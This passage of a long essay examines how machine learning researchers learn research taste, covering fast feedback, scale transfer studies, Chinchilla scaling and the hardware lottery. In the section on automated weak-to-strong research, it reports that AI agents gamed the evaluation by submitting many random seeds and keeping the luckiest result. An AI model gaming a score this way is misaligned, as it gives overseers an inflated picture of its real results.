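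Six days before the 11% improvement, Karpathy recorded a larger one that came from a person. The time to match GPT-2 fell 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, mainly because he switched to a training dataset that a contributor had discovered. He had tried several other datasets without success. An agent in the public version of autoresearch could not have made this discovery, because it isn't allowed to change the data. Validation losses from before and after the switch are also not comparable, because the switch changed the text on which nanochat measures them.

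Karpathy could still test the new dataset within hours, using a separate score that combines 22 evaluations. So machine learning researchers can get quick feedback on some larger choices too, once they think of trying them.

### Where feedback is slow or misleading

Training involves randomness. When Karpathy repeated one run seven times, three runs missed the GPT-2 target, although the average of all seven passed it. Donoho warns that a set of random tweaks can win a close competition by luck. In OpenAI's contest to train small language models, a new record must beat the old one by a minimum margin, and the improvement must be significant at the 1% level. With the significance test alone, about one in every 100 useless changes would still pass.

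Repeating a run with different random numbers will expose most lucky results, but not a change that happens to suit the particular text on which everyone measures the loss, because the repeat uses the same text. The more often researchers choose changes by their score on one test, the more changes they accept that only suit that test, and only fresh test data can reveal them. Karpathy's 20 changes passed a check of this kind. The public version of autoresearch selects changes only by validation loss, but the larger model also did better than before on the 22 evaluations, even with less training.

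Reusing a test does no harm when doing well on that test is the goal. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones, where the solution doesn't need to work for any other problem.

Experiments on the largest models are much slower. Training one can take months, and a team whose runs take three months can learn from at most four in a row each year. Renting more computers lets the team try more ideas at once, but it doesn't help if the second idea depends on the result of the first. Toner and colleagues report that participants in the Georgetown workshop saw the need for trial and error as a possible limit on how quickly AI could master other fields. The same concern applies to the slow parts of machine learning. Experiments are also expensive, and METR describes the computing for them as a substantial share of the cost of frontier AI research.

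Even a short run can take a long time to prepare. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and how much of it AI might automate for *Automation of AI R&D*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI. One had spent at least a month implementing and testing variants of a single technique. Another estimated that debugging, if it includes everything after the code first fails to work, takes about 70% of coding time. A third said that when code produces wrong results without an error message, the fault is very hard to find.

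These problems make negative results ambiguous. One of the researchers asked what to conclude if an AI agent tries a method from a paper and reports that the method failed. The method may not work, or the agent may have made a mistake. A learner who can't tell which happened will sometimes give up on a good idea because of a bug.

Owen's interviewees also described choices that small experiments don't settle. One said that some new training methods had never worked on small models but now work on large ones. Another stressed choosing an important topic at the start, because a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant however well it goes.

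The workshop participants discussed "messy" tasks, which have vague goals or results that are hard to measure. Test designers avoid them because cleaner tasks are easier to score. Some participants suspected that the research tasks AI has automated so far are unusually easy to assess, in which case rapid progress on them is weak evidence of progress on other research tasks. When Toner and colleagues published their report in January 2026, they knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting strategy. *TasteVal* has since partly filled this gap by testing how well models choose experiments.

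Some parts of machine learning lack Donoho's third ingredient, a common measure of success. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its answers. They can share data and code as easily as anyone else in the field, but two explanations of the same behaviour can both look convincing. Safety researchers can score a model's behaviour in a test, but they mostly want to know how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. In both areas, researchers can run thousands of quick experiments and still disagree about whether they have made progress.

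### Why thousands of results may say little about direction

The number of results a researcher sees is a poor guide to how much they have learned about long-term value. All 700 of Karpathy's experiments tried to train the same kind of small language model more quickly. They contain a lot of information about how to do that, but they amount to about one case for someone deciding whether to study small language models at all.

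Running experiments in several directions would help only as far as early scores predict long-term value. Suppose that a direction's average early score has a correlation of 0.3 with its long-term value, and that half the variation in the score from a single run is noise. If scores and values follow normal distributions, a researcher who compares two directions using one run of each will pick the better one about 57% of the time. Averaging a million runs of each would remove almost all the noise but raise this only to about 60%. If long-term outcomes had a correlation of 0.7 with value, comparing one outcome from each direction instead would raise it to about 75%.

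Repetition helps much more when the early score is a good proxy. With a correlation of 0.9, which may be realistic for small changes to training code, increasing the number of runs from one to a million would raise the researcher's accuracy from 72% to 86%. Fast experiments are therefore likely to improve tactical taste much more than strategic taste.

### Whether small gains are enough

The difficulty of learning strategic taste may not matter much if most progress in AI comes from small improvements that researchers can test quickly. The best evidence for this is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. An April analysis by METR (2026) covers 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup on the same hardware.

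With help from an AI model, METR's analyst classified each record by how original the idea was. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting or updating a library, and moderate changes that took some expertise together produced about a 21-fold speedup. If the contributions multiply, the deeper ideas added only a further factor of about 1.5.

These small gains also spread to other projects. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. Many of the latest improvements came from the speedrun, although cheaper and faster hardware also reduced the cost.

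However, some of the shallow changes depended on deep work elsewhere. One contributor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a newly released tool. METR counts this as shallow because the contributor mainly had to adopt the tool, but its developers had done much harder work. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, compared with 1.6-fold for ideas they invented during the contest. Fast feedback may be very useful for applying ideas from slower research, and the gains could shrink if that research stopped producing them.

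The record also leaves out failed attempts, so it can't show how much effort each gain took. A small model may also be a poor guide to what matters at the frontier. METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains come from ideas whose benefits grow with scale. But one of the contest's deep ideas did spread to the frontier. Contributors introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model during training, in the third record-setting run, and the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted it.

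AI agents are getting better at this kind of work. In backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test based on the speedrun, agents including autoresearch mostly tuned settings and recovered only 9.3% of human progress. A different test, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, tested 18 models on reducing the number of training steps by improving only the method that updates the model being trained. They started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap, while no other model closed more than 54%. People had chosen the problem and the score, so this result, like those of *TasteVal*, is mainly evidence of tactical taste.

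Donoho thinks that shared data, code and challenges explain more of AI's progress than deep learning does, and that other methods would have improved similarly with as much investment. Earlier contests in speech and face recognition had brought large gains with older techniques. If he is right, researchers in a field with fast feedback need less strategic taste, because enough small improvements can make up for a mediocre choice of direction.

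The 2012 ImageNet contest is evidence against this, at least over a few years. Every team had the same labelled photographs and the same measure of error. AlexNet, a deep neural network, had an error rate of about 15%, while the best entry from any other team had about 26%, close to the previous year's winning rate. Donoho points out that later research has found other designs that could have matched AlexNet, but nobody had entered one. Once AlexNet existed, its value was clear from the contest almost immediately. But Geoffrey Hinton, whose students built it, had by then worked on neural networks for decades, and for much of that time other methods often scored better.

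## Whether small experiments predict results at large scale

A laboratory that can afford to train its largest model only once or twice a year has to choose the design, data and settings beforehand. It relies mostly on small-scale runs, which are cheap and are used to predict which method will do best in a much larger run. The changes Karpathy's agent found on a 12-layer model carried over to a 24-layer model, but the largest commercial models need far more compute than either.

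### How rankings can reverse

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's loss falls as training compute grows. The usual form is

loss = E + A ÷ C^α

where C is the compute in FLOP, A sets the height of the curve and α sets how quickly it falls. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Suppose E is zero, and two methods have losses of 10·C^−0.05 and 20·C^−0.07. The second method starts worse but improves faster. The curves cross where C^0.02 = 2, which gives C = 2^50, or about 10^15 FLOP.

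| Compute (FLOP) | Loss of first method | Loss of second method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| 10^15 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 10^18 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| 10^21 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

A laboratory that compared the methods at 10^12 FLOP would choose the first, but at 10^21 FLOP that method would need about 240 times as much compute to match the second.

Testing each method at two sizes would reveal the different slopes, but small measurement errors can greatly change the predicted crossing. Suppose the laboratory runs both methods at 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP and draws a line through each method's two results. If it measures all four losses perfectly, it will predict the crossing correctly. If it measures the second method's loss at 10^13 FLOP as 1% too high, the predicted crossing moves to about 8 × 10^15 FLOP. An error of 2% moves it to about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, which is 200 times the correct value.

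### Choosing training data with small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how often results from small models lead to the right choice of training data for a larger model. They trained models on 25 data recipes, which combined and filtered text from the web and other sources in different ways. For each recipe, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used three random seeds for each combination of recipe and size, which set the model's starting point and the order of the data.

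One study compared 300 pairs of training recipes, checking whether the winner at a small model size also won at 1 billion parameters. It judged the models by their average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Decision accuracy, the share of pairs with the same winner at both sizes, was about 80% for models with 150 million parameters, so the small-scale result was wrong for about 60 pairs. Training a model of that size takes about 2% of the compute needed for the larger one.

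Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of fitting scaling laws to results at several sizes, and none gave better decisions than ranking at a single size for the same compute. Scaling laws should in principle do better, because they can predict that one option will overtake another as size grows, which a ranking at one size can't show. But the measured trends crossed often, and it was hard to tell real crossings from random variation.

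Some benchmarks were much easier to predict than others. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs. SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about social situations, was hard to predict at every size. The final ranking on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, could be predicted better than chance only from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models themselves.

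Even for the large models, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points on most benchmarks for some recipes. If two such recipes truly differ by 2 points, comparing one run of each will rank them correctly about 76% of the time, and comparing the averages of three runs of each about 89%.

Changing how small models are scored sometimes helped more than making them larger. Small models get almost every programming problem wrong, so their accuracy hardly distinguishes good data from bad. But a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 5% was probably trained on better data than one that gives it 1%. When Magnusson and colleagues ranked small models by this probability, decision accuracy on two programming benchmarks rose from about chance to 80%. The change didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks.

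### How fixed training settings mislead small runs

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every recipe at a given model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong comparison, because a company normally tunes the settings to the data it has chosen and so needs to know which data will give the best model after tuning.

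The most important setting was the learning rate, which determines how far each training step moves the parameters. In one test with a 125-million-parameter model, training on a popular dataset gave better results than training on a version with more of the repetition removed. Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking.

Wang and colleagues explain this by looking at a single training step. For a learning rate η, the change in loss is approximately

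change in loss = −aη + bη²

where a measures how well a step that fits the training data also improves predictions on the test text, and b measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose recipe A has a = 4 and b = 6, and recipe B has a = 3 and b = 4. At a learning rate of 0.6, A lowers the loss by 0.24 and B lowers it by 0.36, so B looks better. But A is better when each has its best learning rate, lowering the loss by 0.67 compared with 0.56 for B. At a learning rate of 0.1, where overshooting hardly matters, A is also ahead, by 0.34 to 0.26.

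Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. These runs produce poor models, but only the ranking of the data recipes matters. They tested this on 23 recipes, tuning the larger models separately for each one. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With low ones, it was above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model they tried. Converted in the same way as the citation rankings, these figures imply that the share of recipe pairs in the right order rose from less than 78% to about 88% or more.

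The method can still fail. If recipe A had b = 8, it would still win at a learning rate of 0.1, but B would be better after tuning. Wang and colleagues proved that low learning rates preserve the ranking for a simplified type of model, if the model is large enough. For real language models the evidence is experimental, and the largest models they tested had 1 billion parameters.

### How much tuning small models need

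Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, think researchers have been too pessimistic about small runs because they seldom tune those runs enough. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings, then fitted scaling laws to the best results. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, they saw one but it was imprecise, and with 256, it accurately predicted the loss of models several times larger.

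Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would have to try about 37 combinations at the smaller size, and 10 at the larger, for a 95% chance of finding at least one that good. But the smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor, and about 65,000 such runs use about as much compute as one run with 1 billion parameters.

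Lourie and colleagues then revisited where to put the normalization layers in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. These layers keep the numbers inside the model in a manageable range. The original design put them after each block of computation, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on putting them before it. In experiments that used about as much compute as five training runs of a 1-billion-parameter model, the modern arrangement was easier to tune and improved faster with model size over the range tested.

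This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the accepted answer. One of their two ways of extrapolating predicted that the older arrangement would eventually perform better, but they preferred the other because it relied more on the sizes they had tested. Their method also compares models trained on the same data, so it can't replace tests like those in *DataDecide*.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) tested how well different methods predict the best result with 20 times more compute than any of the runs they learned from. It covered language models and models that match images with text. No combination of a method for choosing the small runs and a method for extrapolating from them was best for both types of model. One formula worked well for language models but failed to predict the best size for the image-text models because it estimated their compute incorrectly.

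### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

Researchers can use small experiments to pick the right method and still misjudge how much it matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures improvements in language models by how much compute they save, so a new method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute has a 10-fold gain.

The researchers first removed or replaced individual components of a small modern Transformer. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Reverting four of them to older versions together barely changed the slope of the scaling law, so these gains didn't depend on scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the improvements tested, including the Transformer itself, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold.

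The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, grew with scale. It was 7.9-fold at a fairly high loss and 29-fold at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Gundlach and colleagues obtained both figures from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and their estimates for larger models assume that the same trends continue.

| Improvement | Gain | Basis |
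|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, higher loss | 7.9-fold | Small runs |
| Transformer over LSTM, lower loss | 29-fold | Small runs |
| Transformer over LSTM, 2017 compute | 77-fold | Extrapolated |
| Early Transformer over LSTM, 2023 compute | 352-fold | Extrapolated |
| Better balance of model size and data, 2023 compute | 3.7-fold | Calculated from published scaling laws |
| All improvements studied, 2023 compute | 3,360-fold | Mostly extrapolated |

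The last figure is very uncertain. It could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes were up to a quarter larger or smaller. Better settings for the LSTM could also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning Transformers.

A researcher who ran only the smallest comparison would still have chosen the Transformer, but would have greatly underestimated its value. An even smaller test might have favoured the LSTM, since the two fitted curves cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, although this is also an extrapolation to runs much smaller than those in the study. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Researchers who rely on small tests would discard these methods, and their value might not be recognised until computers were faster.

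Other advantages shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Kaiyue Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard method for updating a model during training, with ten alternatives. Earlier papers had reported that some of the alternatives could train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. Much of that gain came from poorly tuned comparisons, since changing only the learning rate could double AdamW's speed on a small model. After careful tuning, the best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

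Muon, the method from the NanoGPT speedrun, was among the fastest. It was consistently the best with smaller amounts of training data, but two other methods overtook it at eight times the standard amount. Rankings could also change late in training, when the learning rate falls. Someone who stopped every run halfway to save money could therefore choose the wrong method, even if the model size stayed the same.

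### How Chinchilla corrected Kaplan's scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to work out how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. Training compute, C, is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads. They concluded that the best N grows in proportion to C^0.73, so D grows in proportion to C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with 1,000 times as much compute would make the model about 155 times larger and use only 6.5 times as much text.

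Developers followed this advice for about two years. Then Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found that N and D should both grow as C^0.50. With 1,000 times as much compute, each should grow about 32-fold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of benchmarks.

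Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the error to Kaplan's team leaving embeddings out of its parameter counts. Embeddings are the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Omitting them hardly matters for a large model, but by Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million other parameters has nearly 5 million in its embeddings. As the other parameters grow 1,000-fold, from 1 million to 1 billion, the whole model grows only about 180-fold. Leaving out the embeddings therefore makes the best model size seem to grow faster than it does.

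Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study using Kaplan's range of model sizes and his way of counting parameters, which leaves out the embeddings, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. These gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. So even models this small could have given the right exponent if Kaplan had counted all the parameters.

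In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the procedure step by step. They compared their first result with Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which his team had later adjusted to 0.73. The table shows the exponents they found on one of their two datasets.

| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
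|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each model size instead | 0.50 |

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's team used the same long warm-up for every model, so some small models spent most of their useful training time in it. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the main problem was how the learning rate fell later in training, but correcting this made little difference.

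These errors were biases, so more small runs would not have removed them. The 95% confidence interval for the first row of the table runs from 0.82 to 0.85, far from 0.50. Developers didn't quickly discover the mistake from large runs either, because models built on Kaplan's advice still improved on their predecessors. They couldn't see how much better a smaller model with more data would have been until someone trained one.

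Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) note in *Chinchilla Scaling* that other groups have also found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. But the best ratio between them depends on data quality, and better data calls for fewer tokens per parameter. A rule that is correct for one dataset may therefore need changing for another.

### An AI-discovered method at production scale

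Anthropic tested whether AI agents could make progress on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. The researchers want methods that might one day let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Jiaxin Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

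gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing findings. They recovered 0.97 of the gap at a cost of about $18,000. The agents made faster progress when each started with a different research direction, because otherwise most of them converged on the same few ideas.

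The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The agents could submit unlimited answers for scoring, and some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. The researchers therefore tested two of the methods on new tasks. The best method also worked for checking both mathematics and code, but the other worked only for mathematics.

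The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of preference data. They used a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, rather than the one that had recovered 0.97. Their method improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues blame the untrained strong model's preferences, which the method partly relies on to correct the weak model's mistakes. The method asks the strong model which of two replies is better and measures how strongly it prefers one. On the production data, these preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked only for a one-letter answer, and they suspect that letting the model reason first might have worked better. They also say that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

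This was one attempt with one method, and the model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the loss was due to scale or whether the best method would have transferred. Small tests can also wrongly reject ideas. The researchers report that reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that learned its taste from these experiments would learn to avoid those approaches.

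### Why checking transfer requires larger runs

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply ideas from the social sciences to this problem. Small runs are good for establishing that a change caused an improvement in the small model, because researchers can alter one thing at a time and repeat the experiment. The main risk is to external validity, which is whether the effect is the same in the model they care about. König and colleagues argue that researchers can't settle this with small runs alone and have to check at a larger scale.

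Successful past predictions can make a new one more believable. For example, developers at DeepSeek accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with 1,000 times less compute. Researchers therefore have good reason to trust predictions of loss when they keep the same kind of data and a similar design. They have less reason to trust predictions about new data mixtures, and they can't use small models to study an ability that appears only in large ones.

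Intermediate-size runs take less compute than full-size ones and would reveal an advantage that is already shrinking with scale, like Muon's. But they don't test the last increase in scale, and laboratories rarely train the rejected option at full size.

A laboratory would therefore need a long time to learn from full-size runs alone when to trust small ones. Suppose small runs are right about 80% of model design decisions but only 60% of data decisions. By the same statistical conventions as before, the laboratory would have to check about 82 decisions of each kind to detect the difference. Training both options at full size for every decision would take 328 runs, or 82 years at four runs a year. Magnusson and colleagues could compare 300 pairs because their largest models had only 1 billion parameters, and even so their experiments took about 820,000 GPU hours.

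## How the value of machine learning ideas changes over time

By the time a laboratory had spent 82 years learning when to trust its small runs, its early results would describe models that nobody used any more. Nonstationarity is a serious problem in machine learning, because a change in hardware, data or base models can make a correct lesson false. (A base model is a large model that developers train once on general data and then adapt to particular tasks.)

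### Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that neural networks could learn useful features by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Others had derived the method earlier. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs had used it to read handwritten postcodes, training a network on about 7,300 images.

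During the 1990s, many researchers moved from neural networks to other methods, especially support vector machines, which were easier to train and often did at least as well on the small datasets of the time. Someone who compared the methods fairly in 1998 could reasonably have concluded that neural networks were unpromising.

Then hardware got faster and datasets got larger. In 2004 Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung made a neural network run nearly 20 times as fast by moving it to a graphics processor, a chip designed for video games. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was released in 2009. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, trained on 1.2 million of those photographs in five or six days on two graphics processors. At a twentieth of that speed, each training run would have taken three to four months. AlexNet included some newer techniques, but its designers still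 trained it by backpropagation.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals, and that good ideas can look like failures until a suitable machine exists. Neural networks are one of her main examples. A more recent one is capsule networks, a design for recognising images that includes operations today's chips handle poorly.

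Hooker thinks the problem is getting worse because chips are becoming more specialised. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind explain in Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip designers, that current chips are very good at multiplying matrices, so researchers choose methods that consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Those methods become dominant, and manufacturers then build chips that suit them even better. This is another case of cumulative advantage. A method's success reflects both the quality of the idea and its fit to the hardware, and repeating an experiment on the same kind of chip won't separate the two.

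It is hard to know how often hardware determines which ideas succeed because, as Hooker admits, nobody can easily test what would have succeeded on different machines. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also give the opposing case, that deep learning won on merit because it kept improving with more computing power. If everyone uses the same hardware, ideas at least compete on similar terms.

*GPUs vs brains hardware and architecture* (2023) rejects Hooker's view and attributes most of the differences between brains and artificial networks to the constraints of the hardware each runs on. If that is right, it may make little sense to ask which method is best without specifying the hardware. Researchers can also influence what manufacturers build. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, partly to create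 a market for the chips.

A dominant type of hardware speeds up some research and delays other work. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives the example of text diffusion models, which might be better than Transformers in the long run but lack efficient hardware. A learner who sees text diffusion perform worse than Transformers today can't tell whether the idea is worse or suitable hardware doesn't exist yet.

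### Mixture-of-experts models from 1991 to today

The purpose of an idea can change too. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed training several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much to rely on each. They wanted the experts to learn different parts of a task without interfering with one another, and tested the design by training it to distinguish vowels. Every expert ran on every example, so the design saved no computation.

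The modern version saves a lot of computation because the gating network picks only a few experts for each token. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used this approach in models with up to 137 billion parameters. They explained that earlier attempts at such selective computation had disappointed because graphics processors are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between branches of a program, and because the datasets had been too small to need so many parameters. Each expert also receives only a fraction of the examples in a batch. With 256 experts and 8 in use for each token, a batch of 32 tokens gives each expert an average of one token, which wastes a processor built to handle many at once, while a batch of 4,096 gives each expert an average of 128.

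Even then, the idea wasn't widely adopted right away. Google's Switch Transformer reached 1.6 trillion parameters in 2021. But sparse models were harder to train reliably, and Chinchilla and many other leading models of the next two years used all their parameters for every token. Mistral released a popular mixture-of-experts model in December 2023. A year later, DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, for each token. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, the large models that adopted Muon, are also mixture-of-experts models.

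In 2000, the 1991 idea would have looked like a minor success based on its results, but by 2025 it looked like one of the most important designs in the field. This does not mean that its inventors foresaw how important it would become.

### When a better base model rescues an old idea

In 2016 OpenAI launched Universe, a project to train agents with reinforcement learning to use a computer. *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026) explains that the agent saw only raw pixels, chose actions such as clicking, and received a reward for completing a task like booking a flight. It started with no concept of a button. Today's agents use a similar loop of looking and acting, but they start from a model that has already learned from text and images.

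Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and a base model can make an agent more likely to succeed by accident. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a task, 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If a base model raises that chance to one in 20, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 attempts will succeed.

Reinforcement learning for reasoning changed in value in the same way. The idea of learning by trial and error was decades old when OpenAI's o1, in late 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, soon afterwards, showed how much new base language models could gain from it on problems with checkable answers. By the end of 2025, reinforcement learning on such problems was a major stage of training at the leading laboratories.

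Andrej Karpathy, who worked on web agents as part of Universe, now thinks the attempt came far too early. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively suggests that it may be better to wait if something is extremely hard. This advice is useful to someone who knows what to wait for, but in 2016 it was far from obvious that web agents needed a model trained to predict text.

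### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that these changes tend to go in one direction. If he is right, they might be easier to handle. He saw the same sequence repeated over 70 years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually a general method that uses much more computation overtakes their system. The two general methods he means are search and learning.

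The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton argues that researchers treat the available computation as fixed, although far more becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. If he is right, short-term results are biased as well as noisy. They consistently favour methods with built-in knowledge, so a researcher who learns from them will get better at choosing methods that soon stop improving.

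How soon a research group should drop methods that use built-in knowledge depends on its budget. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of AI computing, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, or 45-fold over a three-year project. But most of that growth comes from spending more. The computing power that a fixed sum buys grows only about 1.4-fold a year. A university group with a constant budget would therefore have about 2.7 times as much after three years and would wait more than eleven years for a 45-fold increase. Methods that use built-in knowledge may remain sensible for that group long after a large company should have dropped them.

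Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful systems also needed a lot of human ingenuity. For example, the designers of image-recognition networks built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton acknowledges this exception in his essay. He also accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle, but claims that they usually have in practice.

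It is harder for a learner to work out which methods the bitter lesson favours. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) reports that researchers at leading laboratories ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will benefit automatically from more computation, and use the answer as a proxy for whether it is worth pursuing. They consider language models the obvious example, but Sutton is less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models depend heavily on human knowledge and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. When Patel asked why such learning couldn't start from a language model, Sutton replied that nothing rules this out, but that in the past people who started with human knowledge became locked into it.

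By 2026, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his rule, because they let developers use enormous amounts of computation but depend on a finite supply of human text. Karpathy accepts part of the criticism but defends training on human text as a crude substitute for evolution, which gives animals a head start before they learn anything. If Sutton and the people who apply his rule can't agree whether it favours the most successful method in the field, anyone using the rule must still rely mostly on their own judgment.

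Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

### How far back a learner should look

A researcher who learns from experience has to decide how much of it is still relevant. Old results reduce noise but may be out of date. Suppose one kind of project now succeeds about 10% of the time, and its success rate has been falling by 2 percentage points with each project. The variance of a single outcome is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. If the researcher estimates today's rate by averaging the last n projects,

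expected squared error = 0.09 ÷ n + [0.02 × (n − 1) ÷ 2]²

The first term is the error from chance, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the error from out-of-date results, which grows with n because the projects in the average have a mean age of (n − 1) ÷ 2 projects. The typical error is the square root of their sum.

| Projects averaged | Error from chance | Error from old results | Typical error |
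|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 15 points | 3 points | 15 points |
| 8 | 11 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| 16 | 8 points | 15 points | 17 points |

Averaging the last 8 projects is best, but the typical error of 13 percentage points is still larger than the 10% success rate the researcher is trying to estimate. The formula slightly understates the error because it ignores that earlier projects had a higher success rate and therefore a higher variance. Correcting for this raises the error to about 15 percentage points, but averaging 8 projects is still best.

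Delayed feedback makes this worse. If the researcher completes three projects a year and each outcome takes two years to be known, the newest result is six projects old. The best average then covers only five projects, and the typical error rises to about 21 points.

The researcher could fit a trend line instead of taking an average. Even with no delay, the trend line would need about 21 projects to beat the average of 8 projects. That would take seven years, and few trends stay steady that long. Random change is easier to handle. If the rate moved up or down by 2 points at random with each project, the best average would cover the last 26 projects, and the typical error would be about 8 points.

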